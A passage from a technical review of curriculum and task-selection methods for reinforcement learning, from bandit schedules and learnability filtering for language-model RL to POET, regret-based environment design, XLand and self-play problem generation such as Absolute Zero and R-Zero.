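1. It picks categories at random, with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), and draws problems from them. The lower the "temperature" τ, the more it favours the category with the highest score.
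2. The model attempts the problems and trains on the results as usual.
3. Each category earns a payment r, the average size of the advantages on its problems, ignoring their signs.
4. The new score is αr + (1 − α)Q, where α sets how quickly old payments fade.

The last step is necessary because the value of a category changes as the model learns. With GRPO's usual scaling and many attempts per problem, a problem with success rate p has a value of 2√(p(1 − p)). This also peaks at p = 0.5, but it falls off more slowly than the learnability score, p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, it is 60% of its maximum, while the learnability score is 36% of its maximum.

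Suppose there are three categories, τ is 0.5, each score has caught up with its latest payment, and all problems within a category are equally hard:

| Category | Early p | Payment | Share of training | Later p | Payment | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.98 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Medium | 0.50 | 1.00 | 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 38% |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.44 | 18% | 0.30 | 0.92 | 48% |

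As the model improves, training shifts towards the hard category, but the easy one never disappears completely. The method also handles categories that an average success rate would misjudge. If half the problems in a category are trivial and half are impossible, the average p is 0.5, but every group is uniform, so the category scores zero.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on three kinds of puzzle and on the MATH problems. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Zebra puzzles are logic grids, and in ARC-1D the player finds the rule behind a few examples. The models trained on the three easiest levels of each puzzle, and the puzzle scores below come from a harder fourth level. The test for the models trained on MATH was AIME 2024.

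| Test | 3B: random | Easy to hard | Adaptive | 7B: random | Easy to hard | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
| Zebra puzzles | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

The adaptive schedule did best on all four tests with the smaller model, but on only two with the larger one, and it came last on ARC-1D. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already handle the harder problems, so it needs less guidance. The gain of 2.5 points on AIME, which they describe as a 33% improvement, is less than one problem out of 30. They also report scores from the best saved version of the model in each run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

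The 3-billion model also trained on all three puzzles together, with one bandit arm for each combination of puzzle and level. On the hardest level, the bandit reached 31.2% accuracy on Zebra puzzles, against 25.4% for random selection, and 32.7% on ARC-1D, against 25.1%. These gains are about as large as those from training on one puzzle at a time. On Countdown, the bandit was only 1 point ahead, but its accuracy stayed stable, whereas accuracy with random selection collapsed partway through training.

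Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, later obtained less favourable results when they compared the bandit with uniform sampling from the same fixed set of difficulty levels, averaging four runs for each result. Across six combinations of model and task, the bandit scored 1.1 to 4.2 points higher in four, and 4.1 and 5.2 points lower in the other two. Most of these differences could be due to chance, since the bandit's score of 40.1% on Countdown had a spread of 8.1 points between runs. Faro and colleagues were also promoting a rival method and may not have tuned the bandit as carefully as its inventors did.

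### Four schedules on one task set

*Ladders of Thought* (Liu, Magelinski and colleagues, 2026) compared random, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and adaptive schedules. Its models learned from worked solutions written by a stronger model rather than through reinforcement learning, so they could learn even from problems they never solved. The problems came from GSM8K, along with easier versions of each, which another model made by replacing some of the facts in a question with a conclusion that follows from them. For example, "Ann has 3 red and 4 blue pens" becomes "Ann has 7 pens", which saves one step of reasoning.

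The problems were grouped by number of steps. The adaptive schedule was again a bandit, but it was rewarded for choosing a group according to how far accuracy on separate validation problems rose above its recent average. This schedule gave the highest average accuracy over five arithmetic tests, and hard-to-easy gave the lowest. Random order trailed easy-to-hard on the five-test average, but on the GSM8K validation problems the model learned about as fast with random order as with the adaptive schedule and also reached high accuracy.

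The two staged schedules give the cleanest comparison because they spend the same number of steps on each group and differ only in direction. Easy-to-hard did better than hard-to-easy. Random order and the adaptive schedule also change the mix of problems, since random order draws from each group in proportion to its size and the adaptive schedule sets its own proportions.

The easier versions probably mattered more than the schedule. In a test of how many to include, average accuracy was 10.2% with none, 38.7% with versions one step easier, 46.1% with versions up to three steps easier, and 42.6% with all of them. The 10.2% figure exaggerates the gain. The 42.6% figure matches the main result for a model with 1.3 billion weights, and that model averaged 28.2% in the main comparison when it trained on the original problems alone. Versions one step easier still added about 10 points over that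 baseline.

### Removal, mix and order

Adaptive selection can help by removing tasks that teach nothing, changing the proportions of the remaining tasks, or presenting them in a better order. Papers usually report the combined effect as the benefit of a curriculum.

| Method | Removes useless tasks | Changes the mix of useful tasks | Changes the order | Extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Yes | No, on average | Only as p changes | Yes |
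| Dropping mastered problems for good | Yes, on the easy side | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| LILO | Yes | Yes, towards p = 0.5 | Yes, as p changes | Yes |
| Self-Evolving Curriculum | By category | Yes, towards p = 0.5 | Yes, as p changes | No |

Two controls can separate the effects. The first trains a second model on the same problems an adaptive run used, but in random order. If the second model does as well, the order did not matter. The second control draws at random from all problems that give mixed results, with no preference for any value of p. If that does as well as LILO, the gain came from removing useless problems. The main comparisons in the papers on DAPO, LILO and Self-Evolving Curriculum include neither control.

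On a rough reading of the existing results, removing tasks has the best support, because it explains the whole DAPO gain and works even when based only on past results. There is some evidence for changing the mix of tasks, since the bandit kept training stable on a mixture of puzzles where random selection led to a collapse on one of them. The evidence for ordering tasks is weakest, since moving from easy to hard in the experiments by Chen and colleagues beat random order on some tests but did much worse on others.

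### The cost of measuring difficulty

Most of the reported savings are in training steps, but selective methods often make more attempts per step. If a quarter of all groups are mixed, dynamic sampling attempts four problems for each one it keeps. Plain GRPO also attempts four problems for each one that contributes to learning, so both methods need the same number of attempts per useful group. Filtering after the attempts makes each update more reliable, but it can't increase the share of attempts that are useful.

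The extra responses matter more when computing power is scarce than when time is. Yu and colleagues reported that total training time hardly changed and that the model reached the same accuracy sooner. In a system that waits for the longest response before each update, extra responses generated in parallel add little time, though they still use computing power.

In LILO's published timings, selection lengthened a PPO step only from 220 seconds to 280, because the extra attempts were quick compared with the weight update. The 2.5-fold reduction in steps on MATH therefore becomes about a 2-fold reduction in time. But each step used four times as many attempts, so the model needed about 1.6 times as many in total to reach the baseline's best accuracy. VinePPO already makes hundreds of attempts per problem to judge partial solutions, so measuring difficulty added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second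 step, and nearly all of the threefold reduction in steps carried over to time.

Foster and colleagues argue that extra attempts would not have helped the baselines, since several had stopped improving. This is plausible for those runs, but a baseline with four times as many problems in each batch would have been a fairer test.

Comparisons with equal numbers of attempts give mixed results. In *CuSearch* (2026), where models answer questions with the help of a search engine, DAPO's filter raised average accuracy by 5.9 points over GRPO at 192 attempts per step. If the discarded groups were not replaced, both methods had the same useful examples, and the gain may have come from larger updates or from dropping the penalty on those groups. Faro and colleagues gave every method 256,000 attempts on a dice probability task. The filter scored 25.4%, against 31.9% for uniform sampling, though the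 filter's score varied by 5.9 points between runs. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports more computation and no gain in accuracy, but its explanation describes removing correct answers from within a group, which DAPO does not do.

The only way to save attempts is to predict p before making them. *SPEED-RL* (2025) saves some by first making four to eight attempts at each problem and completing the full set only if the results are promising. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses each problem's history to predict whether the model will partly solve it, and attempts only the problems that pass this test. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists other ways to predict p, including a trial run on about 3% of the pool and a teacher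 model whose checks take up about 13% of training time.

Predicting the learner's success rate p on a problem takes fewer attempts than measuring it, but the prediction can be wrong. An estimate of p from eight attempts has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, and older results come from an earlier version of the model. *FADE* (2026) points out that methods for selecting problems and methods for dividing attempts among them all depend on such an estimate. The bandit reduces the error by pooling results across a category, but the pooled estimate doesn't distinguish useful problems from useless ones in that category.

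### Why fixed orderings show no benefit

Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from any fixed order, which seems to conflict with these modest gains, but they deliberately avoided schedules that react to performance. They therefore tested only the effect of order, the least well supported of the three. LILO and the bandit also change how often each problem appears, and much of LILO's advantage is in speed, which Mordig and colleagues did not compare.

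The problem pools differ too, and selection helps little if random sampling already provides plenty of useful problems. In one of Mordig and colleagues' tasks, which asked for totals of up to ten quantities, the smaller Llama model at first solved only 4% of the ten-quantity problems. After training it solved 94%, whether the order was random or easy-to-hard, presumably because the mixture already included enough problems of intermediate difficulty.

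Selecting problems by success rate should help most when useful problems are rare in the pool, because random sampling then wastes most of its attempts. Useful problems become rarer late in training, as the model masters more of the pool, but this also leaves fewer of them to select.

### When nothing is left to select

If the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest, no selection rule can help. Dynamic sampling would keep drawing problems forever without filling a batch. LILO would give every candidate a score of zero and choose arbitrarily. The bandit's scores would all decay to zero, and it would eventually sample every category equally.

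When Foster and colleagues' model solved nearly 95% of its GSM8K training problems, LILO could no longer fill a batch with learnable ones, and they had to double the number of candidates. The pool was almost exhausted as a source of reward, but accuracy on new problems was still below 60%, so the model was far from mastering the skill that the problems were meant to teach.

A supply of learnable problems does not guarantee progress either. Foster and colleagues used LILO to further train Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, on its earlier training data. They found many problems with high learnability scores, but accuracy barely improved. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, memorised the problems or forgotten old skills as it learned new ones.

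Faro and colleagues compared training on a fixed pool of tasks with training on a growing one. A program generated dice problems at any chosen level, defined by the number of dice and the number of faces. With a fixed set of levels, the model stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, and the best selection method reached 33.3%. Their method makes small random changes to the levels where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and adds the new levels to the pool. With this method, the model was still improving after 500 steps and reached 71.8%.

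It chooses which levels to build on using a measure of regret, calculated as 1 if the model solved a problem at least once and 0 otherwise, minus the success rate. The score is zero for problems the model always or never solves. With eight attempts, the average score peaks at a success rate of about 26%, so it favours harder problems than the learnability score does.

When Faro and colleagues added new levels at random instead of changing existing ones, accuracy was only 33.5%, about the same as with a fixed pool. Changing existing levels without using regret to choose among them gave 47.1%, and using regret to choose raised this to 62.5%. The full method, which also adds some random levels, gained most on problems where training on the fixed pool had made almost no progress. It solved 72.6% of the hard dice problems, while none of the standard methods solved more than 5.5%.

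## Agents trained in simulated worlds that are generated as they learn

On the dice problems, a model kept improving when the pool of tasks grew along with it. Researchers had earlier tried expanding the pool of tasks for agents, which are programs that act step by step in a simulated world such as a maze or an obstacle course. The world is usually a program with adjustable settings, so an algorithm can produce new versions of it during training. Researchers call each version, such as a particular maze, a level. Many random levels are too easy, too hard or impossible, and the methods differ mainly in how they find the useful ones.

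### Terrain that evolves with the walkers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

A run of POET starts with one pair, a flat course and an untrained network that controls the walker. It then repeats three operations:

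1. **Mutation.** When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, the algorithm makes randomly altered copies of that course. It keeps copies on which the walker's score falls between 50 and 300, and prefers those least like earlier courses. Once 20 courses are active, each new one displaces the oldest.
2. **Training.** Each network practises on its own course. The algorithm tries 512 random variations of the weights and shifts the weights towards the variations that scored best.
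3. **Transfer.** At intervals, the algorithm tests every walker on every other course. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over that course.

One example shows why transfer matters. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, a copy of it began training on a new course with small stumps, where it often stumbled. Several hundred iterations later, the copy had learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, a copy of this improved walker took over the original flat course, and after further training it scored 349. The shuffling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Training on the harder course had led to a better walker on the easier one, which would not have happened under a schedule that only moved from easy to hard.

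In each of three runs, POET tested agents on other agents' courses about 19,000 times, and the transferred agent outperformed the course's own agent in roughly half of these tests. Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times without transfer, and those runs solved none of the hardest class of courses, in which stumps, gaps and roughness all exceed set thresholds.

#### Comparison with direct training

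Wang and colleagues tested whether the hard courses needed this detour by training new walkers from scratch on five courses that POET had solved, using the same training method. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the required 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle, because trying to cross it usually ended in a fall and a 100-point penalty, while standing still carried no penalty. These walkers did receive a training signal, unlike a learner whose every attempt fails, but it led them away from the solution.

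A second control used a conventional curriculum. It started on flat ground and moved the obstacles one step closer to the target course each time the walker scored 200. This often worked for the easiest of three classes of target, but failed on the two harder ones.

These comparisons favour POET in some respects. The targets were courses it had already solved, and it can't be directed to solve a course chosen in advance. The curriculum also got only as many training steps as POET had used on the line of ancestors leading to the target, at most about 25,200. In total, POET trained up to 20 walkers at once for 25,200 iterations, or up to about 500,000 steps. The experiment is good evidence that a single path of rising difficulty can fail where many connected paths succeed, but it doesn't show that POET is an efficient way to reach a particular goal.

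### Counting new worlds created and solved

A run without a fixed goal has no single score that shows whether it is still making progress. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed tracking the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and if some walker eventually solves it. These conditions exclude trivial variations and impossible courses.

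The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. POET built its courses from a few types of obstacle with fixed shapes, and it gradually ran out of new combinations. In the enhanced version, a small network drew the terrain by giving a height for each horizontal position. This network could grow more complex, so in principle it could draw any landscape. The count then rose almost steadily for all 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve.

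The enhanced version also measured novelty in a new way, by comparing how courses rank the walkers. Suppose the algorithm gives the best of three walkers 0.5, the middle one 0 and the worst −0.5. If flat ground ranks walkers A, B and C in that order, its description is (0.5, 0, −0.5). A course with high stumps might reverse the order because C lifts its legs higher, so its description would be (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. A gentle slope that leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from flat ground, however different it looks. This measure requires no knowledge of stumps or gaps, so it could work in other kinds of world.

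Several parts of the system changed at once, but the richer terrain is the most likely cause of the longer rise. When Wang and colleagues tested the new novelty measure and a revised transfer rule separately on the old kind of terrain, each produced the same range of courses as before and changed only the amount of computation needed. The original system therefore probably plateaued because of limits in its terrain generator rather than in the walkers.

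The researchers expected even the enhanced count to flatten eventually, because a walker with a given body can cross only so many kinds of ground. The count also describes the whole population, and individual walkers tend to specialise in their own courses, so a rising count doesn't mean that any one agent is becoming more capable overall.

### Designing levels by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit only its own walkers. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a rule that would work in any world. One candidate was to generate levels at random, but scattered blocks rarely form anything like a maze. Another was to reward a designer network for levels on which the agent scores badly, but the designer could then earn its reward by walling off the goal.

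The PAIRED method rewards the designer for regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's own score. Since the best achievable score is usually unknown, a second agent provides an estimate. The learner and the second agent play each level several times, and the estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the learner's average. The designer and the second agent train to increase this difference, and the learner trains to reduce it.

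Suppose that an agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and more for reaching it quickly:

| Maze | Second agent's best score | Learner's average score | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short, but too hard for the learner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long and too hard for the learner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded only for the learner's failures would get the same reward for each of the last three mazes. If it is rewarded for regret instead, it gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the learner still fails. Once the learner masters that maze, the designer must find a harder one, so a curriculum emerges without a schedule.

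Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes made by people. In the maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained by the designer rewarded for failures and 0% for those trained on random levels. In the one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. All three methods could place the same objects in the same world, and the researchers tuned them equally, so the differences probably reflect how the methods chose levels. But each figure comes from only five training runs with ten attempts each.

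The researchers also proved that if training settles into an equilibrium, the learner ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret, but training isn't guaranteed to settle. The regret estimate also fails when both agents have the same weakness, because a solvable maze that both fail has an estimated regret of zero.

#### Replaying useful levels

A designer network is hard to train because it must place dozens of objects before it receives any reward. Prioritized level replay instead uses random levels and stores the useful ones. Before each episode, it randomly chooses either a new level or a stored one. After the episode, it scores the level and keeps it if the score is high enough. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) bases the score on how far the agent's predictions of its future reward differed from what it received, on the assumption that large errors mean the agent can still learn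 from the level.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extends PAIRED's theoretical guarantee to a version of level replay in which the agent updates its weights only on replayed levels. The agent plays new levels only so that the algorithm can score them. It therefore trains on less of its experience, but nearly all of the experience it trains on comes from high-scoring levels. Level replay usually did better than PAIRED, although *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that later changes to PAIRED made the two comparable.

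#### Editing useful levels

Random generation becomes less effective as the agent improves, because few random levels are then both hard and solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) combined level replay with POET's mutations in a method called ACCEL. ACCEL takes a level the agent has just trained on, makes a few small edits and estimates the agent's regret on the result. It stores the edited level only if the estimate is high. This relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that a small change to a useful level often produces another useful one. Faro and colleagues' method for generating dice problems works similarly.

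In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and added, removed or moved blocks. Its mazes soon had more blocks and longer solutions than those of the other methods. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL's combined success rate on the test mazes was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for level replay. Both methods select levels by estimated regret, so the comparison is fairly direct evidence that editing helps.

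In experiments with walkers, ACCEL reached courses about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% as many simulated steps. It trains a single agent to handle all levels, whereas POET trains a separate walker for each. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not run POET alongside ACCEL, so they compared only the number of steps needed to reach complex courses, not the skill of the resulting agents.

### Where regret stops being informative

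Regret compares the learner with the best policy for each particular level, but the learner may have no way to tell which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, and nothing the agent can see indicates which. The agent gains 1 point for choosing the correct arm and loses 1 for choosing the wrong one.

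If the agent goes left with probability q, its average score is 2q − 1 when the goal is on the left and 1 − 2q when it is on the right. The best possible score is 1 in both cases, so the regrets are 2 − 2q and 2q. The worst-case regret, which is the larger of the two, is lowest at q = 0.5, where both equal 1, so more practice cannot reduce it below 1.

Suppose the designer can also produce ordinary mazes, where the goal is worth 0.9 and there is no penalty for failure. Regret on these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so a designer that maximizes regret will keep producing T-mazes. The agent then makes no progress on ordinary mazes, although it could learn to solve them. The selection rule causes this plateau, though it looks as if the agent has learned all it can.

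Beukman and colleagues address this by training in rounds. After the first round, the agent keeps its behaviour in every situation it could meet on the levels already chosen. The designer then chooses from the remaining levels, and the process repeats. They proved that the worst-case guarantee still holds and that regret on the remaining levels never gets worse. In their experiments, the method kept improving after ordinary regret-based training had stalled. Running it until every level has been chosen is impractical in a large world, so they present it as a proof of concept.

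#### Estimated regret and success rate

Even where regret is informative, a practical system has to estimate it. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the usual estimates in *No Regrets*, using a simulation of a robot finding its way past obstacles. They took 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates p from 0 to 1, and compared each level's estimated regret with its learnability score p(1 − p). One common estimate did not correlate with learnability but correlated slightly with the success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered.

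They suspect the cause is that the agent predicts its own reward poorly. The robot sees only its immediate surroundings, so it often can't tell how well an attempt is going, and its prediction errors stay large even on levels it always solves. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, in which a large error doesn't mean there is something to learn.

Their alternative measures success directly. By default, the agent tries 5,000 random levels, and the algorithm keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores. For the next 50 updates, half the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones, and then the process repeats.

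Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels and retested each trained agent on the ones where it did worst. Agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained with level replay or ACCEL, both in the robot simulation and in mazes. In the robot simulation, average success over all the levels was similar for every method, so the advantage was mainly in reliability on hard levels. With four robots at once, learnability sampling beat training on random levels, but the regret-based methods did not.

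A further control showed that regret itself works as a score in this world, even though the usual estimates of it don't. The researchers trained agents only on solvable levels and scored each level by 1 − p, which is close to the true regret. This did about as well as the learnability score. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the same formula did poorly because it gave those levels the highest scores.

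The learnability score would not solve the T-maze problem. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25. The method of Rutherford and colleagues would still visit other mazes, but only because it always includes random levels. The method needs tasks with a clear success or failure and a simulator fast enough to try thousands of extra levels.

Success in mazes may also be weak evidence of success in richer worlds. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024) tested level replay, learnability sampling and two other methods in several environments, including the dungeon game NetHack and the multiplayer world Neural MMO. All four were far less effective outside the environments they were developed in.

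### XLand and AdA

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents at DeepMind on a much larger range of tasks. A task in their simulated world, XLand, combines three parts:

- The **world** consists of a three-dimensional landscape, movable objects and the players' starting positions.
- The **game** gives each player a goal, built from simple conditions joined by "and" and "or", such as "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere".
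- The **other players** are agents with their own goals, which the learner cannot see.

The learner receives a reward at every step where its goal is met. A small change to any of the three parts gives a related but different task, so the space contains many possible stepping stones.

Most random tasks are poor practice, so the system let the agent play each proposed task several times and compared its scores with a simple control policy's. It kept a task if the agent rarely scored highly but usually did better than the control policy, and if the control policy did badly. These conditions excluded tasks the agent had mastered, tasks on which it made no progress, and tasks that rewarded almost any behaviour. The thresholds changed during training.

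Each new generation of agents first learned to imitate the best agent of the previous generation, then continued with its own training. Earlier agents also served as opponents and partners. The final agent had played about 700,000 different games. It earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never practised.

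Improvement from one generation to the next doesn't isolate the curriculum's effect, because later generations also benefit from more total training and better opponents. Stooke and colleagues obtained more useful evidence by removing one component at a time. They found that filtering tasks, rather than sampling them uniformly, was particularly important, and that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. But removing the filter changes the mix of tasks as well as their order, so this experiment doesn't show that moving from easier to harder tasks caused the improvement.

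AdA, DeepMind's 2023 successor to its original XLand agent, trained in an extended version of XLand. It could attempt the same task several times in a row and use what it remembered from earlier attempts. Its developers compared uniform sampling with two adaptive methods, a filter like XLand's and a form of level replay. Both produced better agents than uniform sampling, so selecting tasks helped at this scale too. In separate experiments, agents also improved when they had a larger pool of tasks or began by imitating an earlier agent. The novelty of AdA's behaviour began to level off after about a month, and these comparisons don't explain why.

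### Competition in a fixed world

Learning opponents can also provide a curriculum, even if the world around them never changes. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, teams of hiders and seekers trained against each other among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers found a quirk in the simulated physics that let them ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too, after which no new strategies emerged.

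Each team's success created the other's next problem, so the stages arose without anyone scheduling them. But there are a limited number of useful ways to use a few boxes and ramps. In their POET paper, published earlier that year, Wang and colleagues had argued that competition over a fixed task can't keep producing new abilities, and that the environment must change as well.

### Language models as designers

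Random edits work well when a level is a grid of blocks but badly when it is a computer program, because most random changes to a program break it. Language models can write working programs, and since about 2024 researchers have used these models to create training environments as code.

The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several approaches. EnvGen generates environments that target the agent's weakest skills. DiCode keeps an archive of levels and creates new ones from the most valuable, much as ACCEL does. OMNI-EPIC keeps only environments that a language model rates as interesting. This test can rule out near-copies of one task, which a success rate cannot do, but a particular agent may still learn nothing from a task that passes.

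Other systems use generated worlds on a larger scale. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent built on the language model Gemini that follows instructions in video games. It also practised in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, while Gemini set tasks and estimated rewards. *EnvDreamer* (Swain, Han and Torralba, 2026) used language models to generate 20,000 three-dimensional environments that passed automatic checks. Agents trained in such environments performed competitively on tests of navigation and of moving and handling objects.

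*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with pretrained agents, which improve by reviewing each round and writing playbooks for later agents. Shelters appeared by round 4 and ramp crossings by round 10, far faster than in OpenAI's experiment, where the agents started untrained. Pretrained agents may already have read about these strategies, so the speed doesn't show how quickly an agent could discover them by practice.

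#### What a matched control adds

A matched control is a second copy of the same learner that trains for equally long on worlds from the same generator, but with the worlds chosen at random. Without one, a demonstration can't show how much the choice of worlds contributed to an agent's improvement, which might have come from extra practice, the variety of the worlds, or what the model already knew. It also can't show that the agent needed to train in an easier world first, since the agent might have learned the harder task anyway. The published improvements of SIMA 2 and the agents in *AgentGarten* are mainly over their own earlier performance, so they don't rule out these possibilities.

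#### A model that adjusts its own training levels

*From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the language-model experiment with the most informative controls. A model with 4 billion weights learned to plan routes for several pieces on a grid with holes, without letting the pieces collide. Training had three rounds. After each of the first two, the model read a summary of its own failures and chose settings for the next round's puzzles, though it did not write the puzzles itself. For each grid size from 3×3 to 10×10, it set the share of puzzles of that size, the density of holes, and how often a piece would have to wait for another.

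All training puzzles had two pieces, and the tests had three, four or five. The table gives the share of valid solutions:

| Who chose the training levels | 3 pieces | 4 pieces | 5 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| One random configuration throughout | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| The original, untrained model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The model in training | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |

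Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from practice on a single random configuration. Letting the model choose the levels as it trained added another 3.6 to 11.3 points. The model in training also chose better than its untrained version, which used only grids of 6×6 or smaller in the second round. The model in training kept all sizes but gave only 5% of the puzzles to the largest grids, where it was learning little. Chen and colleagues concluded that practice had made the model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses.

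The controls leave some doubt about this because the random configuration never changed, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing levels well from the benefit of changing them at all. A fairer comparison would use a new random configuration each round, or one set by a simple rule such as favouring sizes with middling success rates. The tests contain between 900 and 1,200 puzzles for each number of pieces, so the 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of test puzzles. But the results don't report the variation across training runs, which could easily account for the 3.6-point gap.

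The gain also depended on the wording of the instructions. When the model in training received full details of the training algorithm as well as its own failures, its choices led to scores of 38.8%, 24.8% and 14.2%, slightly worse than the random configuration. Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of background information and picked the one that scored highest on these same tests, so the scores reported for that combination are probably somewhat too high.

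The model in this experiment could only adjust settings that people had defined. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) covers agents that work through a computer's command line. It does not yet report results for a single model that both builds its environments and learns from them, leaving those to future versions.

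## Language models that write their own practice problems

The model that learned to plan routes could only choose settings for a puzzle generator that people had written. In programming and mathematics, a language model can write the problems itself, without outside examples. Reinforcement learning rewards the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty and the solver for answers that a verifier marks as correct, so any marking mistake affects the solver's training. Several such loops have improved a model for a few rounds and then made it worse.

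### Problems checked by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built their loop around short computer programs, because a computer can find the right answer by running them. One model plays both roles. Each task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver has to supply whatever is missing:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
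- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program give a certain output.
- **Induction:** write the program from a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs. The verifier tests it on further pairs that the solver has not seen.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the squares of a number's digits, and chooses 34 as the input. Python runs the program and gets 9 + 16 = 25. In the deduction task, the solver must work out 25. In the abduction task, it must find a number that gives 25, so 34, 43 and 5 would all be correct.

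The proposer doesn't have to know the answer, so it can set problems that it could not solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering the primes from their product can be extremely hard. In their work on learnable information in self-play, Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement in such loops to this gap between setting and solving problems. A model can use its present ability to set and check problems to learn to solve harder ones.

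The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and is told to write something different. Before a task enters training, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Faro and colleagues later used the same formula as their regret measure on the dice problems.

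Zhao and colleagues started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, one general and one specialised in code. The table compares these models' average scores on programming and mathematics tests with those of models that other teams had trained from the same starting points on human-written problems.

| Starting model | Before training | After Absolute Zero | Best result with human-written problems |
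|---|---|---|---|
| General | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Code | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat every model trained on human-written problems by at least 1.8 points. However, their model started from the code model, while its closest rival started from the general one. Training on human-written problems did better by 1.8 points when both started from the general model, but Absolute Zero was well ahead when both started from the code model, although the rival teams also used different training methods.

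Most of the code model's gain was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 without any practice on mathematics problems. Larger code models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The smallest seemed to level off on the kinds of task it practised, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2 points, so the benefit also depends on what a model learned in pretraining.

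### Problems labelled by majority vote

Most mathematics problems written in words don't come with a program that gives the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver's own answers decide. The proposer and solver start as two copies of one model, and each round has four steps:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that counts as correct.
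3. The system keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

The proposer's reward for a question is

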